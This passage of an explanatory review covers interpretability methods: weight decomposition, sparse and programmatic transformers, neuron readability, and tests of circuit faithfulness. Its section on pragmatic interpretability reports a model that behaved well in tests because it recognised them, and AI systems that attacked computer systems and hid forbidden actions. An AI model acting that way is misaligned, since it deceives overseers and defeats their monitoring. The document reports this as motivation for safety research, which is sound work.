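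The reply is a good argument against demanding perfection, but it doesn't fully account for these results. The search already had to use the same r values for all 128 texts in the batch, which was meant to stop it from exploiting quirks of a single text. A collapse under that restriction probably reflects some real defects as well as noise. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that much more robustness is possible.

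The subcomponents' labels also call for caution. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a label of about eight words for each of the 10,000 most active subcomponents, using up to 30 example texts and some statistics. Two query subcomponents in layer 1 respond mainly to tokens just after the start of a text, but their labels don't mention this. Some subcomponents also have more than one function. One on the path from "princess" to "her" responds to both women's names and scientific writing.

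Another difficulty is that nobody has interpreted the network that predicts causal importance. Its stated dimensions imply roughly 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. The subcomponents may be simple, but the rule for when each one matters is not yet understood.

### Decomposing only part of a model

One way to reduce the work is to explain fewer inputs. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted SPD to transformers before VPD existed. They first tested it on a two-layer model trained to do induction. The query and key matrices of both layers and the first layer's value matrix each needed one subcomponent. The second layer's value matrix needed 11, presumably because it has to copy the identity of any of 128 tokens.

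They then decomposed GPT-2 small using two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". The decomposition needed only 96 subcomponents. In the first MLP, two were active only on Bryant's name and one only on "Woods". Suppressing their directions in the original model made the right sport much less likely and had little effect on other examples. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for golf's most famous athlete, so the edit affected only the step from athlete to sport.

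Activations on two sentences cover only a small part of the residual stream, so a subcomponent can have arbitrary weights in the rest without affecting either output. When Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed a model on two prompts alone, the subcomponents reproduced the right outputs on those prompts, but removing any of them badly damaged the model's output on other text.

Their targeted decomposition, published in July 2026, avoids this by training on two streams of text. On the target text, the model has to work with only a few subcomponents while a search removes the remainder. On ordinary text, the remainder stays switched on and covers everything the target doesn't use. Any importance the subcomponents have on ordinary text also adds to the loss, so training pushes it down.

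Vigouroux and Sharkey used it to extract the parts of Bushnaq and colleagues' four-layer model that handle CSS, the language that sets the style of web pages. This took about 7 per cent of the compute of the full decomposition and gave 1,638 subcomponents. A model with only these subcomponents stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, but failed on other languages, where the divergence was 2 or more.

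They also decomposed a 12-layer model, about the size of GPT-2 small, on the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers nearly always complete with "np" and "pd". The model used 248 subcomponents on these prompts. Swapping the write directions of two pairs of subcomponents made it complete "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np", while its predictions on most other text barely changed. This is stronger evidence than removing subcomponents, because they were not trained to be swapped. They tried only these two pairs, so they did not select the best result from many attempts, but short memorised phrases are an easy case.

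Targeted decomposition gives up some detail in return. On the four-layer model, it produced 77 subcomponents for the same two prompts, while the full decomposition uses 1,708. Subcomponents that are always active together on the target text can merge into one, even if they do different things on other text. If the model has two mechanisms for the same task, the method may find only one and leave the other in the remainder. Vigouroux and Sharkey found preliminary signs of this in the CSS decomposition. Anyone trying to erase a fact would need to find both mechanisms.

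### Sparse factors instead of causal importance

Sparse weight decomposition (SWD) reaches much larger models by dropping most of VPD's requirements. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, introduced it in August 2026. It approximates a matrix as the product of two others, W ≈ AB, in which many entries are zero. Each unit in the middle is still a rank-one piece, but it reads from only some of the inputs and writes to only some of the outputs. The fitting procedure minimises the error on a sample of the model's activations:

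```
average of ‖h W − h A B‖²,   with at most K nonzero entries in A and B
```

Here h is an activation vector, written as a row. The method doesn't require training a second network or running an adversarial search, and it needs little data. According to *Sparse Weight Decomposition Checkpoints*, the page for the released files, a replacement for one MLP matrix in GPT-2 small with half of its entries at zero took 16,384 tokens and raised the loss by 0.0009. With three quarters at zero, the loss rose by 0.0083. For a matrix in a model with 3 billion weights, *SWD Checkpoints for Qwen2.5-3B* reports a rise of 0.0007 with half of the entries at zero, using 2,048 tokens.

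Yan and colleagues then ranked the units by their estimated effect on a task. They tested whether the top units were sufficient by setting all the others to their averages, and whether they were necessary by setting only the top units to their averages. On tasks such as identifying the indirect object, SWD needed fewer connections than transcoders to reproduce or destroy the behaviour. In the largest model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion weights, they replaced only one matrix. They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices only in GPT-2 small, where errors accumulate from layer to layer and they had to retrain the nonzero entries.

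Their comparison with VPD is less informative because it changes VPD's main objective, which is to preserve the model's predictions rather than every intermediate activation. The original VPD didn't reproduce the model closely enough for a fair test on single matrices, so they used a version trained to match the matrix's own output instead.

Unlike VPD's, SWD's fitting procedure doesn't encourage the model to use few units on each input, or check that the others can be removed in any combination. A unit with few connections also isn't always easy to understand. A connection from a particular neuron may mean something, but the individual numbers in the residual stream usually have no meaning of their own. SWD can produce candidate units from a large model with little compute, but researchers still have to show that each unit corresponds to a step of an algorithm.

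## Models trained so that their weights can be read

Researchers can train a model so that its weights are simple enough to read, instead of using decomposition methods to look for simpler pieces inside the matrices of an ordinary trained model. The resulting model is weaker or takes more compute to train, and an algorithm found in it may differ from the one an ordinary model uses.

### Transformers that convert into Python

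A compiler can turn a RASP program into weights, but nobody has a general way to turn trained weights back into a program. In 2023 Friedman and colleagues avoided this problem by restricting what a transformer could learn. Their Transformer Programs learn from data and then convert automatically into Python code that behaves identically. A programmer can step through that code with an ordinary debugger.

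One restriction gives each variable its own k dimensions in the residual stream, one for each value it can take, with a 1 for its current value and 0 elsewhere. The stream starts with two variables, the token and its position. Each head reads one variable for its queries, one for its keys and one for its values, and writes its output to k new dimensions. With L layers of H heads, the stream therefore needs (2 + L × H) × k dimensions. With the 144 heads of GPT-2 small and k set to a vocabulary size of 50,000, that would be 7.3 million dimensions, compared with the 768 that GPT-2 small uses. For real text, Friedman and colleagues represent each word as a combination of several smaller variables.

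The other restriction applies to the components. In place of W_QK, a head has a table of zeros and ones with a single 1 in each row, so each query value matches exactly one key value. The head attends to the closest matching token, or to the start token if none matches. MLPs become lookup tables, and a special type of head counts matches.

Gradient descent makes small adjustments, but the choice of which variable to read is discrete. Friedman and colleagues therefore trained a probability for each option and made the sampled choices more definite as training went on. At the end, they kept the most probable option for each choice.

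One of their models learned induction on short sequences of letters and numbers, using the usual pair of heads. The code for the previous-token head lists positions one by one (position 2 reads position 1, and so on) instead of using a general rule for "one position back", and the entry for position 9 breaks the pattern by reading position 0. The list covers ten positions, so the program has no rule for an eleventh. Someone looking at a few attention patterns could easily have missed both facts.

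Friedman and colleagues report that their models performed about as well as standard transformers of comparable size on tasks such as sorting, checking brackets and finding names in text. These tasks are small, and the researchers acknowledge that discrete choices are difficult to optimise. For example, training did not find the reversal program that they could write by hand.

### Holding most weights at zero

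Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, used a looser restriction. Their models, trained at OpenAI on Python code, have the usual softmax attention and MLPs, but nearly all of their weights are zero. After every training step, the researchers set all but the largest entries in each matrix to zero, which leaves about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few dimensions of the residual stream, which makes it hard for the model to spread one feature over many dimensions.

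To measure whether this helped, Gao and colleagues wrote a set of simple coding tasks and looked for the smallest circuit that could still do each one with everything else held at its average. Circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss.

One task is to close a string with the right quotation mark, since Python accepts single or double marks but requires the two ends to match. The circuit needs two neurons in the first MLP and one head in a later layer:

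| Token | First neuron, read by the key | Second neuron, read by the value | Effect on the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double mark | Positive | Positive | Raises the double mark |
| Single mark | Positive | Negative | Raises the single mark |

The first neuron's input weights have the same sign for both marks, so it detects any opening mark, while the second neuron's have opposite signs, so its value indicates which mark appeared. At the end of the string, the head's query is roughly a positive constant, and multiplying it by the key gives a high score wherever the first neuron was active. The head then copies the second neuron's value, and its output weights raise the logit for the double mark if that value is positive and for the single mark if it is negative. A person can follow this calculation from the input to the logits because so few other weights affect it.

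Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and to run as ordinary models of the same ability. At a fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model worse. Larger models ease this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In 2026 Drori combined a sparse core with an ordinary dense output layer, which loses less capability than making the whole model sparse.

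### When a single weight matters

In July 2026 Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked whether one can describe a single weight across all the text a model was trained on, and not just on one task. The method in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* works like this:

1. Set the weight to zero and find the tokens where the model's predictions change most.
2. Show these tokens, with eight more on either side, to a language model, and ask for 100 Python functions that might pick out such places.
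3. Remove the weight everywhere except where a function returns true, and measure the loss. Then do the opposite.
4. Keep the function with the best score and test it on new text.

If D is the rise in loss from removing the weight everywhere, the score is

```
recovery = 1 − (rise in loss with the weight kept only where the function is true)  / D
inverse  = 1 − (rise in loss with the weight kept only where the function is false) / D
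score    = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)
```

Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. Keeping the weight only where the function is true reduces the rise to 0.002, and keeping it only where the function is false reduces the rise to 0.009. Recovery is 0.8 and inverse is 0.1, so the score is 0.8, above the pass mark of 0.75. A function that is always true would score 1, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim reject any function that is true at more than half of all positions.

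The functions that pass can be as simple as a list of tokens. One weight in a model trained on children's stories mattered mostly around words like "called", "shouted" and "voice".

They applied the method to one of Gao and colleagues' models, to a sparse and a dense model by Drori with the same architecture, and to Pythia-70m, a small ordinary language model. The figures are percentages of nonzero weights:

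| Model | Passes on the text used to write the function | Passes on new text | Passes reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

According to the abstract, 12 to 31 per cent of the weights in sparse models are interpretable, which is higher than the figures in the last column. Those figures are safer to quote because they show how much of the apparent success comes from chance. In Pythia, 12 per cent of weights seemed to have a good description until the descriptions were tested on new text.

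The fairest comparison is between the two story models, where sparse training raised the share of passing weights about sixfold. Part of this gap could come from measurement, because single weights in dense models have very small effects, which makes their scores noisy and less likely to pass reliably. But Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that sparse models also did better among weights with effects of similar size. Among the weights with the largest effects, about a quarter passed in the sparse models, though the dense models had hardly any such weights to compare.

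Even in the best model, 85 per cent of the nonzero weights lack a reliable description. The test also covers only MLP weights, so it provides no information about QK and OV circuits. A function that identifies where a weight matters doesn't explain what the weight contributes there, and matching the weight to a step in an algorithm requires knowing that contribution.

### Do ordinary neurons need untangling?

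Sparse training is worth its drawbacks only if ordinary models are hard to read. Between 2020 and 2023, many researchers came to believe that they are, largely because of superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that superposition can arise when small networks learn. Neurons in actual language models also looked confusing. One neuron in a small model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

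*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) looked for superposition in full language models by training classifiers to detect a property of the text from only a few neurons. It found clear examples of neurons devoted to one feature and of features spread over several neurons. This fits the prediction from toy models that the most common and important features have dedicated neurons, while rarer features share neurons.

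More recent evidence favours neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". About 200 neurons, roughly as many units as the autoencoders needed, were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and removing them destroyed nearly all of the behaviour.

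Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse for two reasons. First, they used the MLP's output, after its second matrix had mixed the neurons together, which alone made circuits about 100 times larger. The non-linear operation acts on each neuron separately, which is a reason to expect features to line up with neurons, but this reason doesn't apply to the individual dimensions of the output. Second, they estimated each unit's importance with integrated gradients, which is noisy in deep models. Arora, Wu and colleagues instead used RelP, which treats attention patterns and similar factors as fixed when it passes gradients back.

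A small circuit for one task doesn't show that each of its neurons has only one function, but Cammarata argues that neurons do. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main function. About 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. Cammarata's explanation for most neurons that seem to mix concepts is that they began with one concept and extended to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

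Cammarata also retrained an improved image classifier at sizes spanning a factor of 300. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as all cars, where a larger model had separate neurons for many kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons caused unrelated concepts to share them, the small versions should have been the hardest to interpret, so this result is good evidence against superposition in that classifier's neurons. The 90 per cent figure for language models is much less certain. Cammarata says that it depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included.

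*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives more precise measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts language model that sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations in the chosen experts raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether a passage would activate it. That test compared activating passages with random text, so even a vague description might do well. In a harder test, the neuron's strong activations were simulated token by token from the description, which undid 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

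The count of active neurons left out one expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons under the same rule, not 7.8 per cent. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token, far too many for a person to follow even if each one were perfectly readable. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that the descriptions may fail on unusual text, such as gibberish or attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, where an explanation would be most useful.

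Shone and Dunlap suggest why researchers could disagree about the same neurons. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates both on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated in topic, but in both cases the neuron makes "John" more likely. An automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention the name. Neurons that look polysemantic from their inputs may therefore be simple when judged by their outputs.

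They also found that a given output direction means roughly the same thing in most layers, which makes it easier to compare neurons across a model. Facts are still spread across neurons, so making the model get one wrong usually meant changing many neurons, though those neurons generally represented related concepts.

*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) proposes an explanation that could reconcile much of this evidence. It argues that features overlap in the residual stream, where dimensions are scarcest, but not in the neurons, because overlap in both places would create too much noise. Linsefors also points out that VPD found fewer MLP subcomponents than the model has neurons. The four-layer model has about 12,300 neurons, while VPD used only 9,972 subcomponents for its MLPs and attention together. But the model got noticeably worse when it ran on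 the important subcomponents alone, so VPD may have missed some features.

If Linsefors is right, a model can have readable neurons and unreadable weights. A neuron's weights have to pick its inputs out of a residual stream that many features share, so one feature may depend on hundreds of small weights that mean little separately. This would explain how Cammarata can find most neurons clear while fewer than 2 per cent of weights in dense models pass Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's strict test. Ordinary neurons now look like reasonable units for mapping an algorithm's MLP steps. Sparse training is still better for following individual weights, and none of the neuron results show how to read an attention head.

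### Whether to aim at the whole model

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that methods that start from a known behaviour can't give a complete account of a model, because they miss whatever nobody thought to look for. They hope to apply their method to the largest models once someone finds readable units for dense weights. Cammarata thinks neurons are already such units, and wants AI agents to run experiments on them at scale.

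Two of the teams best placed to attempt a complete explanation have moved effort elsewhere. Google DeepMind's team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) that near-complete reverse engineering still seemed far out of reach, and that the field's useful results had come from very incomplete understanding. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which it judged by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few features. Better scores on that measure taught it little about whether the features were useful. When the team tried practical tasks, classifiers built on the features mostly did not handle unfamiliar data better, contrary to its prediction.

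The team now tests its work on "proxy tasks", measurable problems chosen because progress on them should also mean progress on safety. Its main example comes from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 unexpectedly showed no misaligned behaviour in existing tests but had become better at recognising them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. They did not need to know which weights produced the recognition. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, stresses that this simple technique worked better than more complex ones.

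The DeepMind team does not call the ambitious goal useless, and accepts that more time and investment might achieve it. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected that major discoveries rarely come from people who demand a practical benefit within ten years, citing Newton and Darwin. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. The case of the autoencoders suggests that, for either goal, a method's score on its own training objective is poor evidence that the method explains a model.

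Anthropic's reasons, which Lindsey published in December 2026, are more about urgency. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so reading what a model writes is becoming a less reliable way to monitor it. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to those decisions. The team therefore prioritizes work that could help within 6 to 18 months. These reasons would hold even if a complete explanation eventually became possible.

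Neurons may be useful for this nearer-term work too. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by reading what activates them and what they write, without training anything. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods. They also helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods tested, which are supposed to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, appear to leave it in the weights and block access to it.

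## Testing whether the map is true

Readable neurons and sparse weights make it easier to propose a map, but a wrong map can be as easy to read as a right one. The tests for a map differ in what they can rule out. Ablation can show that a circuit isn't enough to produce a behaviour. Interchange interventions can show that a component matters but holds a different variable from the one in the map. Causal scrubbing can show that the map leaves out something that matters. Editing can show that the map attributes a behaviour to the wrong weights, and a proof can put an upper bound on how often a model fails on untested inputs.

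### Ablating everything outside the circuit

A high faithfulness score shows that a circuit can produce the output using the information the ablation leaves in place, but it doesn't show what each head in the circuit does.

The score also depends heavily on how one ablates. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind every such score:

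- how finely to divide the model (into layers, heads or neurons, for example)
- whether to ablate components, the connections between them or whole paths
- what value to put in their place
- at which token positions to do it
- whether to start from the clean or the corrupted prompt
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything else

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices.

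They then retested the indirect-object circuit, which originally recovered 87 per cent of GPT-2 small's logit difference. Ablating connections instead of whole heads gave much higher scores. When they did this only at the token positions the circuit specifies, which is the closest match to the original claim, the median score was well above 100 per cent. Scores were lower when they used resampling instead of mean ablation, or ablated at every position instead of only the specified ones. A circuit's score also rises if the test keeps all the outgoing connections of the circuit's components instead of only the listed ones. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' experiments, this raised a circuit's accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

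Even the order of the arithmetic matters. Suppose there are only two prompts:

| | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 200% |
| Average | 2.25 | 2.0 | 89% or 138% |

Dividing one average by the other gives 89 per cent, and averaging the two percentages gives 138 per cent. The original study divided the averages, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they averaged the percentages instead.

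Often no choice of ablation is clearly right, because the ablation partly defines the task. In the compiled model that computes the fraction of tokens that are "x", one connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Resampling leaves that information unchanged, so the circuit needs the connection only under zero ablation, which destroys the information. Three automatic search methods that use or approximate resampling had seemed to miss part of the true circuit in two compiled models. All three recovered it perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined the true circuit by resampling too. A faithfulness score therefore means little without the ablation that produced it, and it's worth reporting scores for more than one ablation.

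### Ablating the circuit itself

Researchers test whether the model needs a circuit by ablating it and leaving everything else alone. If the behaviour disappears, the model probably relies on something in the circuit. If little changes, the circuit may still matter, because later components can make up for a missing one, an effect called self-repair.

Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit of the right name, and a later head adds 2.5 more than usual when the first head is ablated. Ablating the first head then lowers the logit by only 0.5. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small compensate in this way when the name movers are ablated. Copy suppression can have a similar effect, because head 10.7 lowers a name's logit less when the heads predicting that name are ablated.

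Because later components can compensate for an ablated head, a small ablation effect is weak evidence that the head is unimportant. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work by McGrath and colleagues showing that, for this reason, patching whole components can miss ones that matter. One check is to ablate the head twice, first with all later components frozen at their original activations and then with those components free to respond. In the example, the effect is 3 in the frozen run and 0.5 in the free run, so the later components repair 2.5 of the damage.

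A large effect from ablation can also mislead. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) compared the damage from ablating circuits of different sizes. For the indirect-object circuit, resampling the entire model did less damage than resampling the circuit alone. The same was true of GPT-2 small's greater-than circuit, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. Presumably a mixture of activations from two prompts can disrupt the model more than a complete set from the wrong prompt. Zero ablation did not produce this pattern. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge the circuit by.

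### Strict tests and worst cases

Shi and colleagues also turned the usual criteria for circuits into three statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit and the model should be about equally likely to outscore each other.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path added to it.

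They applied these tests to six published circuits, including the "docstring" circuit, which a small model uses to predict the next argument name in a Python function's documentation.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, small model | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring, small model | Fail | Fail | Pass |
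| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Removing about 20 per cent of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, or 50 per cent of those in the greater-than circuit, had little effect on faithfulness. But both circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90 per cent of the model's connections.

The equivalence test is harsh because it counts how often the circuit scores below the model, not by how much, so a circuit that always scores slightly lower fails. A pass isn't conclusive, since it means only that the test found no difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real one.

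An average can also hide prompts on which the circuit fails. Miller and colleagues found that the indirect-object circuit's score varied widely from prompt to prompt, with the middle half of the prompts spread over as much as 50 percentage points. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the worst cases directly. For each of three circuits, they combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 corrupted prompts and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's on all million pairs:

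| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

Many of the worst prompts for the indirect-object circuit involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The greater-than circuit did much better, and its top prediction matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

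Some of these failures may be due to the ablation rather than the circuit. The corrupted prompts could mention different objects and places from the clean ones, so resampling brought in unrelated information. Seven of the ten worst cases for the docstring circuit used the same corrupted prompt, from which the circuit tended to predict the word "file". The mean of 5.15 for the indirect-object circuit is also very high, which suggests this ablation was unusually harsh.

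Checking for bad cases doesn't take many samples. If 1,282 prompts are drawn independently, the 96th percentile of their results gives an upper bound on the true 95th percentile with 95 per cent confidence. This guarantee covers only the kind of prompt sampled, and the indirect-object prompts mentioned only eight different objects.

### Swapping a variable in a small sum

Ablation can show that a head matters, but an interchange intervention tests what the head holds. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone claims that it computes (a + b) + c, with one head's output holding the intermediate sum S = a + b. The test uses two inputs:

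```
base:    a = 1, b = 2, c = 3    S = 3    output  6
source:  a = 4, b = 5, c = 7    S = 9    output 16
```

In the algorithm, replacing the base's S with the source's gives 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher then runs the network on the base and replaces the head's output with its output on the source. If the claim is right, the network should also give 12. Other possibilities lead to other answers:

| What the head's output holds | Network's answer after the swap |
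|---|---|
| a + b | 12 |
| b + c | 13 |
| a alone | 9 |
| The whole sum | 16 |
| Nothing that affects the answer | 6 |

Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. The measure comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on its variables have the same effects as the matching interventions on the network. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) explains that 100 per cent accuracy means the algorithm faithfully describes the network under the interventions tested. Real models rarely reach that level; in an earlier study of how the language model Alpaca solves a simple reasoning task, the accuracy was around 85 per cent.

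How informative the accuracy is depends on which pairs of inputs are tested. If the source in the example were 4, 5 and 3, a head that held the whole sum would also give 12, so the test would not distinguish it from a head that held a + b.

The head could also pass the test on every pair by copying a and b separately and leaving a later layer to add them, which would still give 12. To rule this out, one can compare the head's outputs for 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3, which should be identical if the head holds only the sum of a and b. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) adds that the method assumes different variables occupy separate activations, which may not be true of real networks.

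### Swapping a single direction

A variable may occupy one direction in a component's activations instead of the whole component. To swap it, researchers change the activation along that direction only:

```
patched = base + ((source − base) · v) v,   where v has length one
```

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find the direction v whose swap best produces the answer the algorithm predicts. But such a direction can change the answer through a route the network doesn't normally use.

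Makelov and colleagues show this with a network that copies its input x through three hidden numbers:

```
hidden = (x, 0, x)
output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x
```

The output ignores h₁. It would respond to h₂, but h₂ is always zero, so this pathway is dormant. Only h₃ carries the signal. Now take a base of 1 and a source of 5, and swap along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines h₁ and h₂:

```
base              (1, 0, 1)    output 1
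source            (5, 0, 5)    output 5
base after swap   (3, 2, 1)    output 2 × 2 + 1 = 5
```

The swap gives exactly the answer expected if v held x, although the network never uses v to compute its output. This happens because the difference in h₁ activates h₂.

They found the same effect in GPT-2 small. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look in two places for the position signal that the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers. One was the MLP in layer 8, which the original study had not found to matter, and the other was the residual stream just after that layer. The figures show how far each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100 per cent removes the preference and more reverses it:

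| What the swap changes | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The part of that direction that later weights can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the residual stream, all three swaps have a similar effect, so DAS seems to have found a real signal. In the MLP, a single direction appears to carry much of the signal, yet swapping the whole activation slightly strengthens the right answer. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

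Wu and colleagues, who include some of the researchers behind DAS, reject the word "illusion". They point out that h₃, the direction that really carries the signal in the toy network, would also fail the last test in the table. Part of h₃ lies in directions that the output weights map to zero, and without that part, swapping from 1 to 5 gives 1.8 instead of 5. They also regard the MLP result as a failure to find anything, because the direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2 per cent of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a smaller shift still matters, because three components that each shifted the preference by half could together change the answer.

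The objection about h₃ is a good reason not to rely on that test alone. It doesn't explain why one direction in the MLP should have a large effect when the whole activation has almost none, or why random weights work as well.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) give a more general explanation in *Whose Effect Is It?*. When an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part add up to approximately the effect of swapping the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction. Suppose the two inputs differ by (1, 0) and the output responds to the direction (1, 1). Swapping everything changes the output by 1. Swapping only along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) changes it by 1.207, and swapping the rest changes it by −0.207. Training that rewards a larger effect will favour the halfway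 direction, even though it describes the difference between the inputs less well.

In six small language models, Tanyel and Ayvaz compared swapping the whole activation with swapping only the direction found by DAS. They did this at 18,221 places, each a part of the sentence at one layer. Swapping the direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At the verb in a film review, at layer 10 of one model, swapping the whole activation produced 9 per cent of the effect of switching the review, while swapping the learned direction produced 86 per cent.

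The training objective explains most of the excess. Just before the output, DAS with its usual objective typically gave 1.6 to 3 times the effect of switching the entire input, depending on the model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained it to match that effect instead of exceeding it, the typical error was 3 per cent. The learned direction usually has the same exaggerated effect on new examples, so testing on them doesn't solve the problem. Anyone who reports a learned direction should therefore also report the effect of swapping the whole activation.

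### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions test the parts that a map includes. Parts outside the map can still affect the output, as Gupta and colleagues found when they trained the InterpBench models. Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, also tests these omitted parts by changing everything that should make no difference if the map is correct and checking whether the output stays the same.

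Under the account, the head's output for the sum 1 + 2 + 3 depends only on S, which is 3. The researcher can therefore replace that output with its value on any other input where S is 3, such as 0, 3, 8. The path that carries c can take its value from any input where c is 3, and components outside the account can take theirs from random inputs. The researcher then works backwards, applying the same procedure to the head's inputs. If the account is right, the answer is still 6, but if the head also carried information about c, the 8 would affect the answer.

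A high score means that the replacements did little harm to the model's performance on average, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. A vague account can also score perfectly. If it treats the whole network as one step that depends on the entire input, it permits replacements only from identical inputs, which change nothing.

The biggest obstacle is the amount of computation required. Different paths through a network can need replacements from different inputs, so a full test has to treat each path separately. At each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, a path can go through one of 12 heads or bypass them all, which gives 13¹² (about 23 trillion) paths before counting the MLPs. Miller and colleagues left this kind of test out of their experiments, noting that the number of paths often makes it intractable.

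### Editing weights

All the tests so far change activations. A researcher can test a claim about weights by changing them and seeing whether the behaviour changes as predicted. In the addition network, doubling the weights that carry b should turn a + b + c into a + 2b + c. The answer for 1, 2, 3 should rise from 6 to 8, and answers should stay the same whenever b is zero.

Producing the desired output by editing a model's weights doesn't prove that the map is true. ROME, a method for changing facts in a language model, adds a rank-one matrix to an MLP's output weights so that, for example, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Researchers chose where to edit partly by patching activations to find where the model recalls the fact. But Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that such edits also work in layers where patching suggests the fact isn't stored. So the best place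 to edit need not be the one patching identifies.

Makelov and colleagues connect this to dormant pathways. In GPT2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2, they could closely approximate many ROME edits by changing the MLP's activations along one direction. They measured success with the rewrite score:

```
rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)
```

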